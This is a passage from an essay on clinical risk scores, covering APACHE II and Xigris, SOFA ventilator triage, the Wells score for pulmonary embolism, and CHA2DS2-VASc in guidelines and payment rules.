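| 3 to 24 | 82 of 436 (19%) | 83 of 437 (19%) |
| 25 to 53 | 128 of 414 (31%) | 176 of 403 (44%) |
| All patients | 210 of 850 (25%) | 259 of 840 (31%) |

The drug's whole benefit appeared in the sicker half of patients. The researchers had planned to compare patients by APACHE score, but the cutoff of 25 was just the median score in this trial. A score that predicts death well does not necessarily predict who will benefit from a drug, and a difference between subgroups in a single trial can easily be due to chance.

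The restriction had practical reasons. Xigris raised the risk of serious bleeding, and Gonzales (2002), in *Drotrecogin alfa-Recombinant Human Activated Protein C (Xigris)*, put its cost at about $7,000 for a 70-kilogram patient. The Cleveland Clinic's pharmacy dispensed it only on the order of an approved senior doctor, after a physician and a pharmacist had both reviewed the case.

The man with 24 points would fall just outside the label's example, but scoring one point lower on the coma scale would bring him to 25. Zimmerman and colleagues report that several studies had trouble measuring the coma scale in as many as 43% of patients, largely because sedated patients can't respond normally. A one-point error could therefore determine whether a patient met the threshold.

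A second trial, in 2,640 lower-risk patients, found no benefit; 18% died on Xigris and 17% on placebo. That supported the lower limit but did not show that the drug worked above it. In 2011, Keegan and colleagues called the use of APACHE II to select patients for Xigris "an accepted practice", but noted that little evidence supported using such scores for individual care.

The decisive trial enrolled about 1,700 patients with septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Marco Ranieri and colleagues reported that 26.4% of patients on Xigris died within 28 days, compared with 24.2% on placebo. The trial selected patients by shock rather than by an APACHE score of 25 or more, so they did not match the original subgroup exactly, but they were the high-risk patients the drug was supposed to help. Lilly withdrew Xigris worldwide in October 2011.

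### Ranking patients for ventilators

In their written plans, pandemic planners gave a related score even more authority. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), published in 1996, gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. Its designers meant it to describe how badly organs were failing, not to predict survival. A protocol proposed for Ontario in 2006 would have excluded patients with more than 11 points from intensive care during a severe influenza pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, many American states and hospitals had or adopted plans that used SOFA to help rank patients for ventilators.

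The argument for a score is stronger in a shortage. If two patients need the last ventilator, one will go without it whatever method the hospital uses. The hospital therefore needs only a reasonable estimate of who is more likely to live, rather than near-certainty that a patient will die. The same reasoning supports the score that ranks patients waiting for a liver. A published rule also spares the doctor at the bedside from choosing between patients alone.

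But SOFA ranked COVID-19 patients poorly by risk of death. Robert Raschke and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed a ventilator. Its c-statistic was 0.59, barely better than chance, while age alone scored 0.66. Most of these patients had the same failing organ, the lungs, so a score that adds up failures across six organ systems could do little to distinguish them.

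Critics also thought the score unfair. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found in 2021 that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients, who could therefore have lost their place to white patients with the same chance of survival. One likely cause is that SOFA gives points for high creatinine, which can come from long-standing kidney disease. Disability groups objected that patients who could not speak before falling ill would lose points on the coma scale and look sicker than they were. In 2020, Utah agreed with federal civil rights officials to change its plan to account for such disabilities.

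### Why groups and not individuals

Knaus blames technology for APACHE's limited role at the bedside. He had hoped that computers would collect the data automatically and help doctors judge whether treatment was working, but hospital systems could not exchange the information. This probably explains why APACHE IV lost out to a simpler score, but it can't explain why SUPPORT failed to change bedside decisions, because its researchers delivered the estimates by hand.

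The alternatives to the score better explain why it was used to compare hospitals but not to make bedside decisions. Nobody can look at the patients of 40 hospitals and judge by eye which hospital has the sicker ones, so the only alternative was the crude death rate, which was plainly worse. At the bedside, the alternative was a doctor who predicted about as well, could watch the patient respond to treatment and knew the family. Following the score at the bedside would also have meant accepting that some patients who might have lived would die. In a comparison of hospitals, an error about one patient hardly changes the result, and a director who disputes the ratio can ask for a better adjustment next year.

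Both exceptions began outside the treating team, one with a drug label and the other with plans for a shortage. In each case an institution needed a cut-off it could write down and defend, and it took one from a familiar score. Neither had evidence that patients did better when that cut-off decided their treatment.

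## The Wells score: a rule that works as part of a testing pathway

The doctors in SUPPORT received estimates of their patients' survival, but no treatment depended on those estimates. When emergency doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lung, its estimated probability determines which test comes next. They often get this probability from the Wells score, which Philip Wells and several colleagues developed in Canada.

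A pulmonary embolism can kill within hours, but its main symptoms, breathlessness and chest pain, usually have a less dangerous cause. Doctors need a scan to confirm an embolism, and most hospitals now use CT pulmonary angiography, which shows the arteries of the lungs after an injection of dye. The scan exposes the patient to radiation and sometimes finds clots too small to matter, which doctors may treat with blood thinners that can cause bleeding.

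Wells, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Excluding Pulmonary Embolism at the Bedside without Diagnostic Imaging*, list seven items:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in the leg (swelling, and pain when the doctor presses along the deep veins) | 3 |
| An embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis | 3 |
| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 |
| Three or more days in bed, or surgery in the past four weeks | 1.5 |
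| An earlier clot in a deep vein or the lung | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Cancer, if treatment is palliative or took place in the past six months | 1 |

Doctors use the score with a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment that the body releases when it breaks down a clot. Infection, surgery, pregnancy and old age also raise D-dimer, so a positive result proves little. A negative result is evidence against a clot, but it is strong enough to justify skipping the scan only if a clot was already unlikely.

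In the 2001 version, a score below 2 meant a low probability, 2 to 6 a moderate one and more than 6 a high one. A patient with a low score and a negative D-dimer needed no scan. Many hospitals now use a two-level version, in which patients with more than 4 points go straight to CT and those with 4 or fewer have a D-dimer test first.

### One patient and two scores

A hypothetical 45-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever, a cough and a sharp pain when she breathes in. Her pulse is 108, and she has none of the other risk factors or signs in the table. The doctor thinks pneumonia is more likely than an embolism, so the patient's score is 1.5.

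In the 2001 study, 1.3% of patients with a low score had a clot. The D-dimer test was positive in 79% of all patients with a clot and negative in 78% of those without one. Among 1,000 patients like this woman, 13 would have a clot, and the test would miss about 3 of them. It would be negative in about 771 of the other 987. A negative result therefore lowers her probability of a clot from 1.3% to 0.4% (3 in 774), and she can go home without a scan.

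A second doctor examines the same woman and thinks an embolism is at least as likely as pneumonia. That raises her score to 4.5 and puts her in the moderate group, where 16.2% of patients had a clot. Of 1,000 such patients, 162 would have a clot, and the test would miss about 35 of them. It would also be negative in about 655 of the 838 patients without a clot, so a negative result would still leave her with a 5% chance of having one. She needs a scan under either version of the pathway.

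These sums depend on the blood test being equally accurate in both groups. The study's results were close to the calculated figures. Among patients with a negative test, 0.5% of those with a low score and 6.1% of those with a moderate score had a clot.

### The doctor's opinion as part of the score

The two doctors found the same pulse and symptoms, and only their opinions differed. Wells and colleagues did not strictly define the item about other diagnoses. They told doctors to judge it from the history, the examination, a chest X-ray, an ECG and any blood tests they thought necessary. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* calls the item a notable limitation because doctors may answer it differently.

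This makes it harder to tell whether a doctor deferred to the rule. A doctor who wants an X-ray but finds no tender bone has to override the ankle rules if the patient can walk. But a doctor who wants a scan can often get the Wells score to support it by changing one answer, and the record will then show that the doctor followed the rule.

Two patients in the 2001 study had a low score and a negative D-dimer, but their doctors ordered lung scans anyway, and the scans indicated an embolism. Wells and colleagues suspected that the doctors had misunderstood the judgment item. They reasoned that a doctor worried enough to order the scan should have given the patient that item's three points. That may be right, but the same reasoning could reclassify almost any successful override as a scoring mistake. Wells and colleagues also pointed out that a scan indicating an embolism would be right only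 about 40% of the time in patients at such low risk, so the two may not have had a clot.

Doctors therefore defer to the pathway more narrowly than they would to a fully objective rule. They defer when they think another diagnosis is more likely and would have ordered a scan to be safe, but don't order it because the score is low and the D-dimer is negative. They still do much of the estimating, but the pathway sets the threshold below which the remaining risk is low enough to skip the scan.

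### Safety without a scan

The 2001 study included 930 patients at four Canadian hospitals. Of the 527 patients with a low score, 7 had a clot, as did 55 of the 339 with a moderate score and 24 of the 64 with a high score. The pathway made imaging unnecessary for 47% of patients, whereas the group's earlier protocol, which had no D-dimer test, required imaging for everyone.

Doctors initially ruled out an embolism in 849 patients, and five of them (0.6%) had a clot in the next three months. Four of the five had not received all the tests the pathway required.

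The Christopher study, published in 2006, tested the two-level version with CT in 3,306 patients at Dutch hospitals. About a third had a score of 4 or less and a normal D-dimer, and doctors did not scan them. Among those who were not taking blood thinners for another reason, 0.5% had a clot within three months, which shows that skipping the scan in this group was safe. The rate was 1.3% among untreated patients whose CT scan had shown no embolism, but this does not make the blood test better than CT, because the unscanned patients had a lower risk to begin with.

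Neither study had a comparison group whose doctors worked by judgment alone. They showed that the whole pathway was safe, but not how much the score contributed.

### The score against gestalt

*Clinical decision rules for excluding pulmonary embolism* (Lucassen, Geersing and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies of clinicians' overall judgment (gestalt) and of several scores, including the revised Geneva score, which does not include an item for the clinician's judgment.

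| Method | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestalt | 15 | 85% | 51% |
| Wells score, scores of 2 or more positive | 19 | 84% | 58% |
| Wells score, scores above 4 positive | 11 | 60% | 80% |
| Revised Geneva score | 4 | 91% | 37% |

The low sensitivity of the third method is less of a concern because the D-dimer test detects most of the clots that the score misses. Both the rules and gestalt safely excluded embolism when combined with a sensitive D-dimer test. Lucassen and colleagues still recommended rules because gestalt had lower specificity.

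That is a weak reason, because gestalt was only seven percentage points less specific than the Wells score at almost the same sensitivity, and it was more specific than the revised Geneva score. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination's *Clinical decision rules for excluding pulmonary embolism*, an independent appraisal, judged the conclusions too strong for the evidence. It also reports that gestalt plus one type of D-dimer test excluded an embolism in 52% of patients, 0.7% of whom had one, while the Wells score plus the same test excluded it in 40%, 0.9% of whom had one. The figures for gestalt came from only two studies.

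In 2013, Andrea Penaloza and colleagues compared the methods in the same 1,038 French and Belgian patients. Doctors' unaided judgment had a c-statistic of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the Wells score and 0.66 for the revised Geneva score. Doctors were better than the Wells score at identifying both low-risk and high-risk patients. Among patients whom doctors considered low-risk, 7.6% had an embolism, compared with 12.6% of those with a low Wells score. In the high-risk groups, the figures were 72% and 58%.

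The comparison may have been biased against the scores. NEJM Clinician notes that doctors recorded their gestalt at the time, while researchers calculated the scores afterwards. A researcher can read a pulse above 100 from a form, but can't easily work out whether the doctor thought pneumonia was more likely than an embolism. Almost a third of these patients had an embolism, compared with 9% in the Canadian study, so the doctors were also assessing patients who looked much sicker.

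Still, the results suggest that the judgment item is useful, because the score without a judgment item did worst, the score with one did somewhat better, and judgment alone did best. The case for the Wells score then rests more on its other advantages than on its accuracy. A junior doctor can use it, colleagues can check most of it, and everyone in the department knows which score leads to which test.

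### What happened when doctors left the pathway

Roy, Verschuren and colleagues (2006), in *Appropriateness of diagnostic management and outcomes of suspected pulmonary embolism*, followed 1,529 patients at 116 French emergency departments and one in Belgium. Judged by international guidelines, doctors tested 43% of patients inappropriately, including 8% of those with a confirmed embolism and 57% of those in whom doctors had ruled one out.

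Many of those doctors had presumably stopped testing too soon. Among untreated patients, 7.7% of those with an inappropriate work-up had a clot in the next three months, compared with 1.2% of those with an appropriate one. Doctors were more likely to depart from the guidelines when patients were old or pregnant or had heart failure, and such patients may have had a higher risk anyway. After adjustment for these differences, the odds of a clot were still about four times as high after an inappropriate work-up. In the Canadian study, four of the five missed clots also followed incomplete testing.

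Departing from the ankle rules usually leads to an unnecessary X-ray, but departing from this pathway can also leave a dangerous clot untreated. The pathway therefore has to keep some doctors from ordering unnecessary scans and others from ending testing too soon.

Departments that had no written pathway and did not score patients had about 2.5 times the odds of inappropriate testing. The group then tested a remedy in *A computerized handheld decision-support system to improve pulmonary embolism diagnosis* (Roy et al., 2009), which randomly assigned 20 French emergency departments to use either a handheld computer or posters and pocket cards. The computer calculated the revised Geneva score, but doctors could enter their own estimate of the probability instead. After each test, it updated the probability and displayed a recommendation to rule out an embolism, diagnose one or keep testing.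 A work-up counted as appropriate if the final probability was below 5% or above 85%.

The share of appropriate work-ups rose by 30 percentage points with the computer and by 11 with the cards. After adjustment, the difference was 19 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 36. *Use of handheld computers in clinical practice* gives the final shares as 55% with the computer and 26% with the cards, so nearly half of the work-ups in the computer group were still not appropriate. Among patients with appropriate work-ups, those in the computer group had fewer tests, an average of 1.8 compared with 2.3 in the card group.

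Part of the gain may have come from better record-keeping. Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018) explains that when a doctor recorded no initial probability, the researchers assumed the least favourable one. If the doctor had ruled out an embolism, they assumed 85%, which made it hard for the work-up to count as appropriate. Doctors using the computer recorded an estimate for 83% of patients, compared with 37% for doctors using the cards. The trial was also too small to show whether fewer patients had clots later.

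The French computer let doctors make the estimate themselves if they wanted to, and governed only when to stop testing. An American hospital that built the Wells criteria into its ordering software had less success. *Effectiveness and acceptability of a computerized decision support system* (2011) reports that doctors departed from the software's advice in 27% of cases. They scanned 15 patients who had a low score and a negative D-dimer, and found no embolisms. They did not scan 44 patients despite a high probability, and two of these later proved to have clots. Doctors complained about the time the tool took and said they preferred their intuition, and the hospital removed it.

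### Simpler rules take over

Later rules leave less to the doctor's judgment. The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC) are eight yes-or-no items, such as being under 50 and having a pulse below 100. A patient who meets all eight needs neither a D-dimer test nor a scan. A randomised trial in French emergency departments, published in 2018, compared PERC with usual care. Relias Media's *The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria in Low-risk Patients* reports that PERC was no worse at identifying patients who would have no embolism in the next three months. Doctors scanned 13% of patients in the PERC group and 23% in the usual-care group. But PERC applies only to patients whom the doctor already considers low-risk, so using it still depends on the doctor's judgment.

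YEARS, a Dutch rule, keeps three of the seven Wells items, which NEJM Journal Watch lists as signs of a clot in the leg, coughing up blood, and an embolism being the most likely diagnosis. A patient with none of the three needs no scan if her D-dimer is below 1,000 ng/mL, while a patient with any of them needs a level below 500 to avoid one. YEARS drops the pulse, recent surgery, cancer and earlier clots, which anyone can verify, but keeps the doctor's opinion on whether an embolism is the most likely diagnosis. If the woman with the cough had a D-dimer of 800, the first doctor would send her home and the second would scan her.

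Age-adjusted D-dimer is simpler still, because it changes only the threshold for the blood test. For patients over 50, the threshold is ten times their age, so a 70-year-old's result counts as negative up to 700 instead of 500. A laboratory can print the new threshold on the report, so the doctor has nothing extra to remember.

These changes reduce the number of scans but make testing somewhat less safe. HealthDay describes Milou Stals and colleagues' analysis of 20,553 patients from 16 studies. In that analysis, strategies that varied the D-dimer threshold with the patient's probability of having a clot, as YEARS does, avoided the most scans but also had the highest predicted rate of missed clots.

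### How the pathway became expected practice

Guidelines in Europe and the United States adopted the sequence of probability, D-dimer and CT. European cardiology guidelines set it out, and in Britain the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence's (NICE) guideline NG158 specifies the two-level Wells score. ACEP Now, a magazine for American emergency physicians, reported in 2015 that the American College of Physicians had issued similar advice, including the age-adjusted threshold.

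American plans to enforce the pathway went further, but were only partly carried out. *Trends in Imaging for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism Across US Health Care Systems* (Wang, Miglioretti and colleagues, 2020) describes how five medical societies advised against scanning low-risk patients with a negative D-dimer or a negative PERC result. The advice was issued between 2012 and 2014 as part of Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary tests. The National Quality Forum, which reviews measures of medical care, endorsed a measure of avoidable scans for embolism. Medicare was to pay for such scans only if doctors had first consulted decision-support software, but it never began refusing payment and dropped the programme in 2024.

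British hospitals measure themselves against a standard for yield, the share of scans that find an embolism. *Appropriateness of CT Pulmonary Angiography Requests at Croydon University Hospital* (Khadka and Haji, 2025) reports that the Royal College of Radiologists expects a yield of 15% to 35%. In October 2024, doctors at this London hospital recorded a Wells score for only 4 of the 58 patients they scanned. The hospital then made the score and the D-dimer result compulsory fields on the electronic request form, and in September 2025 doctors recorded a score for 84 of 96 patients.

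The yield fell from 19% to 16.7%, so the form changed what doctors wrote down far more than whom they scanned. Of the 84 patients with a recorded score, 73% had more than 4 points, enough to justify a scan without a D-dimer test. A year earlier the figure was 64%, although the auditors had calculated most of those scores themselves from the notes. Chance could easily explain the rise, but it could also have happened because some doctors decided to scan first and then gave the patient three points for the judgment item.

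### More scans despite the pathway

In the seven American health systems that Wang, Miglioretti and colleagues studied, annual CT scans for embolism rose from 1.8 per 1,000 people in 2004 to 9.9 in 2016. CT was replacing the older type of lung scan, but use of the older scan fell only from 1.7 to 0.9 per 1,000. Growth in CT use slowed after 2010 but did not stop.

The American College of Cardiology's *Trends in CT Pulmonary Angiography Use for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* (2023) summarises a study of 26 emergency departments in six European countries. Scans rose from 836 per 100,000 visits in 2015 to 1,112 in 2019, and diagnosed embolisms rose from 138 to 164. Doctors found one embolism for every six scans in 2015, but only one more for about every 11 scans added by 2019. More of the embolisms they found were low-risk.

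The latest American figures show a low yield. *Nationwide Analysis of CTPA Yield Rates Using the EPIC Cosmos Database* (Viswanathan, Volin and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 6.5 million scans done at 1,614 hospitals between 2021 and 2024. Only 7.9% found an embolism, about half the British minimum. At one large emergency department, the number of scans rose by 49% between 2017 and 2023, while the yield stayed at about 9% (Radiology Business, *PE CT studies have risen nearly 50% in recent years*).

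The D-dimer test itself may have caused some of the growth. *A highly sensitive ELISA D-dimer increases testing but not diagnosis* (Kabrhel, Matts and colleagues, 2006) reports what happened when an American hospital introduced a fast version of the test. These are its figures, converted to rates per 10,000 emergency patients:

| | Just before | Just after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test for embolism | 136 | 258 | 242 |
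| D-dimer test | 39 | 183 | 177 |
| Scan | 102 | 136 | 139 |
| Embolism diagnosed | 20 | 27 | 24 |

Before the new test was introduced, doctors scanned 75% of the patients they investigated, and just afterwards they scanned 53%. The test spared many patients a scan, as the pathway's designers intended. But doctors investigated nearly twice as many people, so the total number of scans rose by a third. The small rise in diagnoses could be due to chance.

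Wells and colleagues foresaw in 2001 that doctors would test more low-risk patients as D-dimer became widely available, and thought this reasonable for a disease that can kill. The pathway begins only once a doctor suspects an embolism, and the score doesn't limit whom a doctor may suspect. When ruling out a clot required a scan, doctors had some reason not to check for one in a young patient with a pulled muscle. The D-dimer blood test made checking easy, but a false positive then led to a CT scan.

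We can't tell from one hospital how much of the national growth had this cause. CT also became faster and easier to get, and Applied Radiology's *CT Imaging Use in U.S. Emergency Departments Nearly Doubles* (2025) reports a surge since 2013 in every type of emergency CT, most of which involve no D-dimer test. Many doctors also skip the D-dimer test. In a comparison of emergency departments in Indiana and the Dallas area, those that ordered more D-dimer tests tended to have a higher yield, when we would expect a lower one if the test were the main cause of needless scans.

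Studies of the pathway's effect on doctors' decisions have found modest benefits. Wang, Bent and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Clinical Decision Rules on Computed Tomography Use and Yield*, pooled four studies in which using the Wells criteria raised the yield, the share of scans that found an embolism, from 9% to 12%. They could not pool the results for the number of scans. More recently, Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces volume of CT pulmonary angiogram requests* reports that after a 12-hospital American system added a decision tool to its ordering software, scans fell by nearly 15% and the yield did not change. If the number of patients stayed the same, doctors also found about 15% fewer embolisms, so the tool seems to have made them scan less without making them better at choosing whom to scan.

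Some radiologists want hospitals to require a D-dimer blood test before a CT scan instead of recommending one. Health Imaging's *Radiology directed mandates required to curb long-term overuse of CT* quotes one of them, Hyo-Chun Yoon of the Hawaii Permanente Medical Group. A requirement would stop doctors from ordering a scan without first doing a blood test that could have ruled out a clot. But they could still order the blood test for people who never needed any test for a clot, and some of those people would test positive and qualify for a scan.

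## CHA2DS2-VASc: how guidelines and payment gave a weak predictor great authority

Doctors prescribe anticoagulants, or blood thinners, for pulmonary embolism, but far more people take them for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. For more than a decade, doctors in much of Europe and the United States have used a score called CHA2DS2-VASc to help decide which patients with atrial fibrillation should take anticoagulants. It ranks patients much less accurately than APACHE II, with a c-statistic of about 0.65 compared with 0.86. Yet APACHE II rarely changed a patient's treatment, while one point on CHA2DS2-VASc can change what a guideline recommends, what a British general practice earns and what Medicare pays for.

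In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting properly. Blood can pool and clot there, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Warfarin and similar anticoagulants reduce this risk by about two-thirds, and aspirin-type drugs by only 22% (Lip, Nieuwlaat and colleagues, 2010, *Refining clinical risk stratification for predicting stroke*). But anticoagulants also cause bleeding, sometimes in the brain, so a patient at low risk of stroke may be worse off taking them. Quinn, Severdija and colleagues (2017) estimated that for the average patient, the benefits and harms balance at a stroke risk of about 1% to 2% a year.

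### One woman, three totals

Brian Gage and colleagues built the first score, CHADS2, by combining two older schemes. Lip's group at the University of Birmingham extended it into CHA2DS2-VASc in 2010. European guidelines removed the point for female sex in 2024.

| Finding | CHADS2 (2001) | CHA2DS2-VASc (2010) | CHA2DS2-VA (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
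| Age 75 or over | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or mini-stroke | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vascular disease, such as an earlier heart attack | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Female sex | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest possible total | 6 | 9 | 8 |

A 66-year-old woman with high blood pressure has 1 point under CHADS2, 3 under CHA2DS2-VASc and 2 under CHA2DS2-VA, the 2024 version. Under CHADS2 she was at intermediate risk, and many guidelines of the time let her doctor choose between warfarin and aspirin. Lip and colleagues counted 2 or more points on their new score, CHA2DS2-VASc, as high risk, which made her a clear candidate for an anticoagulant. She is still a clear candidate under CHA2DS2-VA.

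### How well the scores predict strokes

CHADS2 looked accurate at first. *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001) followed 1,733 Medicare patients discharged without a warfarin prescription, 94 of whom were readmitted with a stroke. CHADS2 had a c-statistic of 0.82, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for the two older schemes. The stroke rate rose steadily with the score, from 1.9 per 100 patients a year at 0 points to 18.2 at 6 points.

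CHADS2 did much worse in the patients Lip and colleagues used to test its successor, CHA2DS2-VASc. The test included 1,084 people from a European survey who were not taking anticoagulants at the start, and only 25 had a stroke or another clot within a year. When both scores divided patients into low, intermediate and high risk, the c-statistic was 0.586 for CHADS2 and 0.606 for CHA2DS2-VASc. The confidence interval for CHA2DS2-VASc ran from 0.513, barely better than chance, to 0.699.

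With so few events, the rates at each score were erratic. Clots occurred in 3.9% of patients with 3 points but only 1.9% of those with 4. The rate at 9 points was 100% because the only patient with that score had a clot. The researchers also lacked one-year results on clots for 31% of the patients they had selected.

Lip and colleagues chose the risk factors mainly from earlier research and used these 25 events to test the score. When they analysed all the factors together, only female sex had a statistically significant link to clots. The sample was too small to show that the other factors, such as high blood pressure and heart failure, were irrelevant. European guidelines later removed female sex from the score.

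An older score from the Framingham heart study did better in the same patients, with a c-statistic of 0.638. Lip and colleagues objected that it used a complicated formula and that no current guideline had adopted it. The Framingham score also put only 10% of patients in the high-risk group, so doctors who relied on it might have denied many others an anticoagulant. CHA2DS2-VASc put 76% in that group, which Lip and colleagues preferred because, in their view, "undertreatment is more harmful than overtreatment".

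Their best argument for the new score was that it identified people who could safely go without treatment. None of the 103 patients with 0 points had a clot. But by the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 3% a year, which is above the break-even point. Much larger Danish data later showed that the rate was below 1%, so the claim was right.

The c-statistic has stayed modest in later studies. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* found that it ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 over the years in British records. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification*, a Finnish study, gives about 0.65 as typical of all scores that use only clinical factors. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Predictive Performance of Stroke and Bleeding* found a range of 0.58 to 0.71 across studies of people with kidney disease.

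### The same score, different stroke rates

A doctor deciding whether a patient is above the break-even point needs to know the patient's actual risk, so a score's calibration matters as much as how well it ranks patients. Guidelines rely on each score corresponding to a fixed stroke rate, but Quinn and colleagues point out that the rate at a given score may differ greatly between populations. Studies differ in whether they recruit patients in hospital or in general practice, and in what they count as a stroke.

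Shah, Eckman and colleagues (*Net Benefit of Anticoagulation in Atrial Fibrillation Changes Markedly*) trace the American threshold of 2 points to a group of drug trials in which patients with that score had a 2.2% yearly risk of stroke. At that rate, 1,000 people would have 22 strokes a year, and a treatment that prevents two-thirds of strokes would avert about 15. If the true rate where those people live is 0.7%, the treatment would avert about 5 and cause just as much bleeding.

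Shah's group then worked out how much this matters for 33,434 American patients, 27,179 of whom had 2 or more points (HealthDay News, 2018). The estimated benefit of warfarin for those 27,179 was almost four times as large with Danish stroke rates as with Californian ones. The best threshold for treatment was 3 points with the Californian rates, 2 with Swedish rates and 1 with the rates from the drug trials. With the Danish rates, it was worth treating everyone.

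### Into the guidelines

The European Society of Cardiology added CHA2DS2-VASc to its guidelines in August 2010, six months after the paper appeared and before the large Danish study. Lip was on the panel that wrote them. At first the guidelines recommended the new score mainly for patients with few CHADS2 points. In its 2012 update the society preferred the new score outright, and the American College of Cardiology's *ACCEL* (2013) quotes a French cardiologist's summary that a patient with 0 points should take nothing to prevent clots, "not even aspirin". Britain's guideline body, NICE, and the main American heart societies adopted the score in 2014, although nobody had run an impact study of it.

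Drug companies had an interest in the change. Lip had disclosed consulting work for several of them, including Bayer and Boehringer Ingelheim, which were about to sell new anticoagulants that need no regular blood tests. The 2010 paper argued that such drugs would let guidelines suggest considering treatment for anyone with a single risk factor. A low threshold can benefit both patients and drug companies, and later evidence on patients with 0 points suggests that the score did not simply serve the companies.

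The guidelines now set these thresholds:

| Guideline | Recommends an anticoagulant | Suggests considering one |
|---|---|---|
| European (2024), using CHA2DS2-VA | 2 or more | 1 |
| American (2023), using CHA2DS2-VASc or another validated score | Yearly risk of 2% or more, roughly 2 points in men and 3 in women | Yearly risk of 1% to 2%, roughly 1 point in men and 2 in women |
| NICE (2021), using CHA2DS2-VASc | 2 or more | 1, in men |

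A 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure has 2 points on CHA2DS2-VASc and 1 on CHA2DS2-VA. The British guideline recommends offering her an anticoagulant, while the European and American guidelines recommend only considering one. For a man of the same age with the same history, all three suggest only considering treatment.

Once a guideline's recommendation is standard, the score sets a default. Doctors don't have to explain following it, but they should have a reason for departing from it. The guideline still can't compel a doctor to prescribe, and patients may refuse.

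### Payment for using the score

British general practices earn part of their income by meeting targets in the Quality and Outcomes Framework. From 2012, the framework paid them to record a CHADS2 score for patients with atrial fibrillation and to treat those at higher risk. In 2015 it switched to CHA2DS2-VASc, and a practice earned the full amount for treatment if 70% of its patients with 2 or more points took an anticoagulant. That target later rose to 95%. Practices may leave out patients who decline treatment or for whom it is unsuitable.

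American medical societies have prepared similar measures. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) lists five as suitable for public reporting or for linking to pay. One is recording a validated stroke risk score every year, and another is prescribing one of the newer anticoagulants when the patient needs it. These measures also exclude patients who decline.

Medicare went further and made the score a condition of payment for a procedure. Many of the clots in atrial fibrillation form in the left atrial appendage, a small pouch in the heart that a cardiologist can close with an implanted device. CMS's *Percutaneous Left Atrial Appendage (LAA) Closure Therapy* at first proposed that the procedure was "not reasonable and necessary". CMS's *Percutaneous Left Atrial Appendage Closure (LAAC)* (2016) then allowed payment under certain conditions. The patient must have at least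 2 points on CHADS2 or 3 on CHA2DS2-VASc, and must be able to take warfarin for a short time but not for the long term. The patient must also have used a decision tool to discuss the choice with a doctor who doesn't perform the procedure.

The 66-year-old woman with high blood pressure meets the score condition with 3 points on CHA2DS2-VASc. A man of the same age with the same history does not, because he has 1 point on CHADS2 and 2 on CHA2DS2-VASc. American guidelines recommend an anticoagulant for both of them. If neither can take one long term, Medicare may pay to close the woman's appendage but not the man's, and the only difference between them is the point that Europe has dropped. Private insurers can copy such conditions. *Left atrial appendage closure devices*, a policy from the American insurer Excellus BCBS, uses the same two thresholds.

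Medicare's threshold works much like the APACHE II cut-off on the Xigris label. A cardiologist who disagrees can still close the appendage in a patient below the threshold, but Medicare won't pay for it outside an approved trial.

### The score or the easier drugs

Far more people with atrial fibrillation now take anticoagulants than when the scores appeared. Campbell Cowan and colleagues (2018) found that in England the share of higher-risk patients taking one rose from 48% in 2006 to 79% in 2016. It is hard to tell how much of this rise came from the guidelines and payments, because newer drugs reached British patients at about the same time as the payments for using CHADS2 and removed much of doctors' reluctance to prescribe. Warfarin interacts with many foods and medicines, and patients taking it need regular blood tests to keep the dose right. The newer drugs, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban,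 come in fixed doses and don't require these routine tests.

Registries show that the growth closely followed the introduction of the new drugs. Lucas Marzec and colleagues (2017) studied American cardiology patients with 2 or more points, and John Camm and colleagues (2017) studied newly diagnosed patients in 35 countries.

| | American patients, 2008 → 2014 | Patients in 35 countries, 2010 → 2015 |
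|---|---|---|
| Any anticoagulant | 52% → 61% | 57% → 71% |
| Warfarin or a similar drug | 52% → 35% | 53% → 34% |
| A newer anticoagulant | 0% → 26% | 4% → 37% |

Use of warfarin fell in both registries, so the newer drugs account for the entire increase. They may not have caused it, since a doctor persuaded by the score to prescribe an anticoagulant would probably have chosen a newer drug. But before those drugs were common, prescribing followed the scores only loosely. Ajay Kakkar and colleagues (2013) found in the same international registry that 38% of patients with 2 or more CHADS2 points were not taking an anticoagulant, while 42.5% of patients with 0 points were taking one.

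Several randomised trials have tested whether reminding doctors of a patient's risk changes what they prescribe. In a trial at 47 English general practices, Tim Holt and colleagues (2017) gave some practices software that alerted doctors to untreated patients during consultations. After six months, 66.3% of eligible patients in those practices took an anticoagulant, compared with 63.9% in the others. The adjusted difference was 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In a trial at 43 Swedish primary care clinics, Lars Karlsson and colleagues (2018) found that 73.0% of patients received the recommended treatment at clinics with an alert, compared with 71.2% at those without.

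An alert had a larger effect in a Boston hospital, where Gregory Piazza and colleagues (2020) enrolled only patients who were not taking an anticoagulant. Three months later, 28% of patients whose doctors had received the alert were taking an anticoagulant, compared with 17% of the others. Most patients in the alert group were still untreated, presumably often because their doctors had already considered the drug and decided against it.

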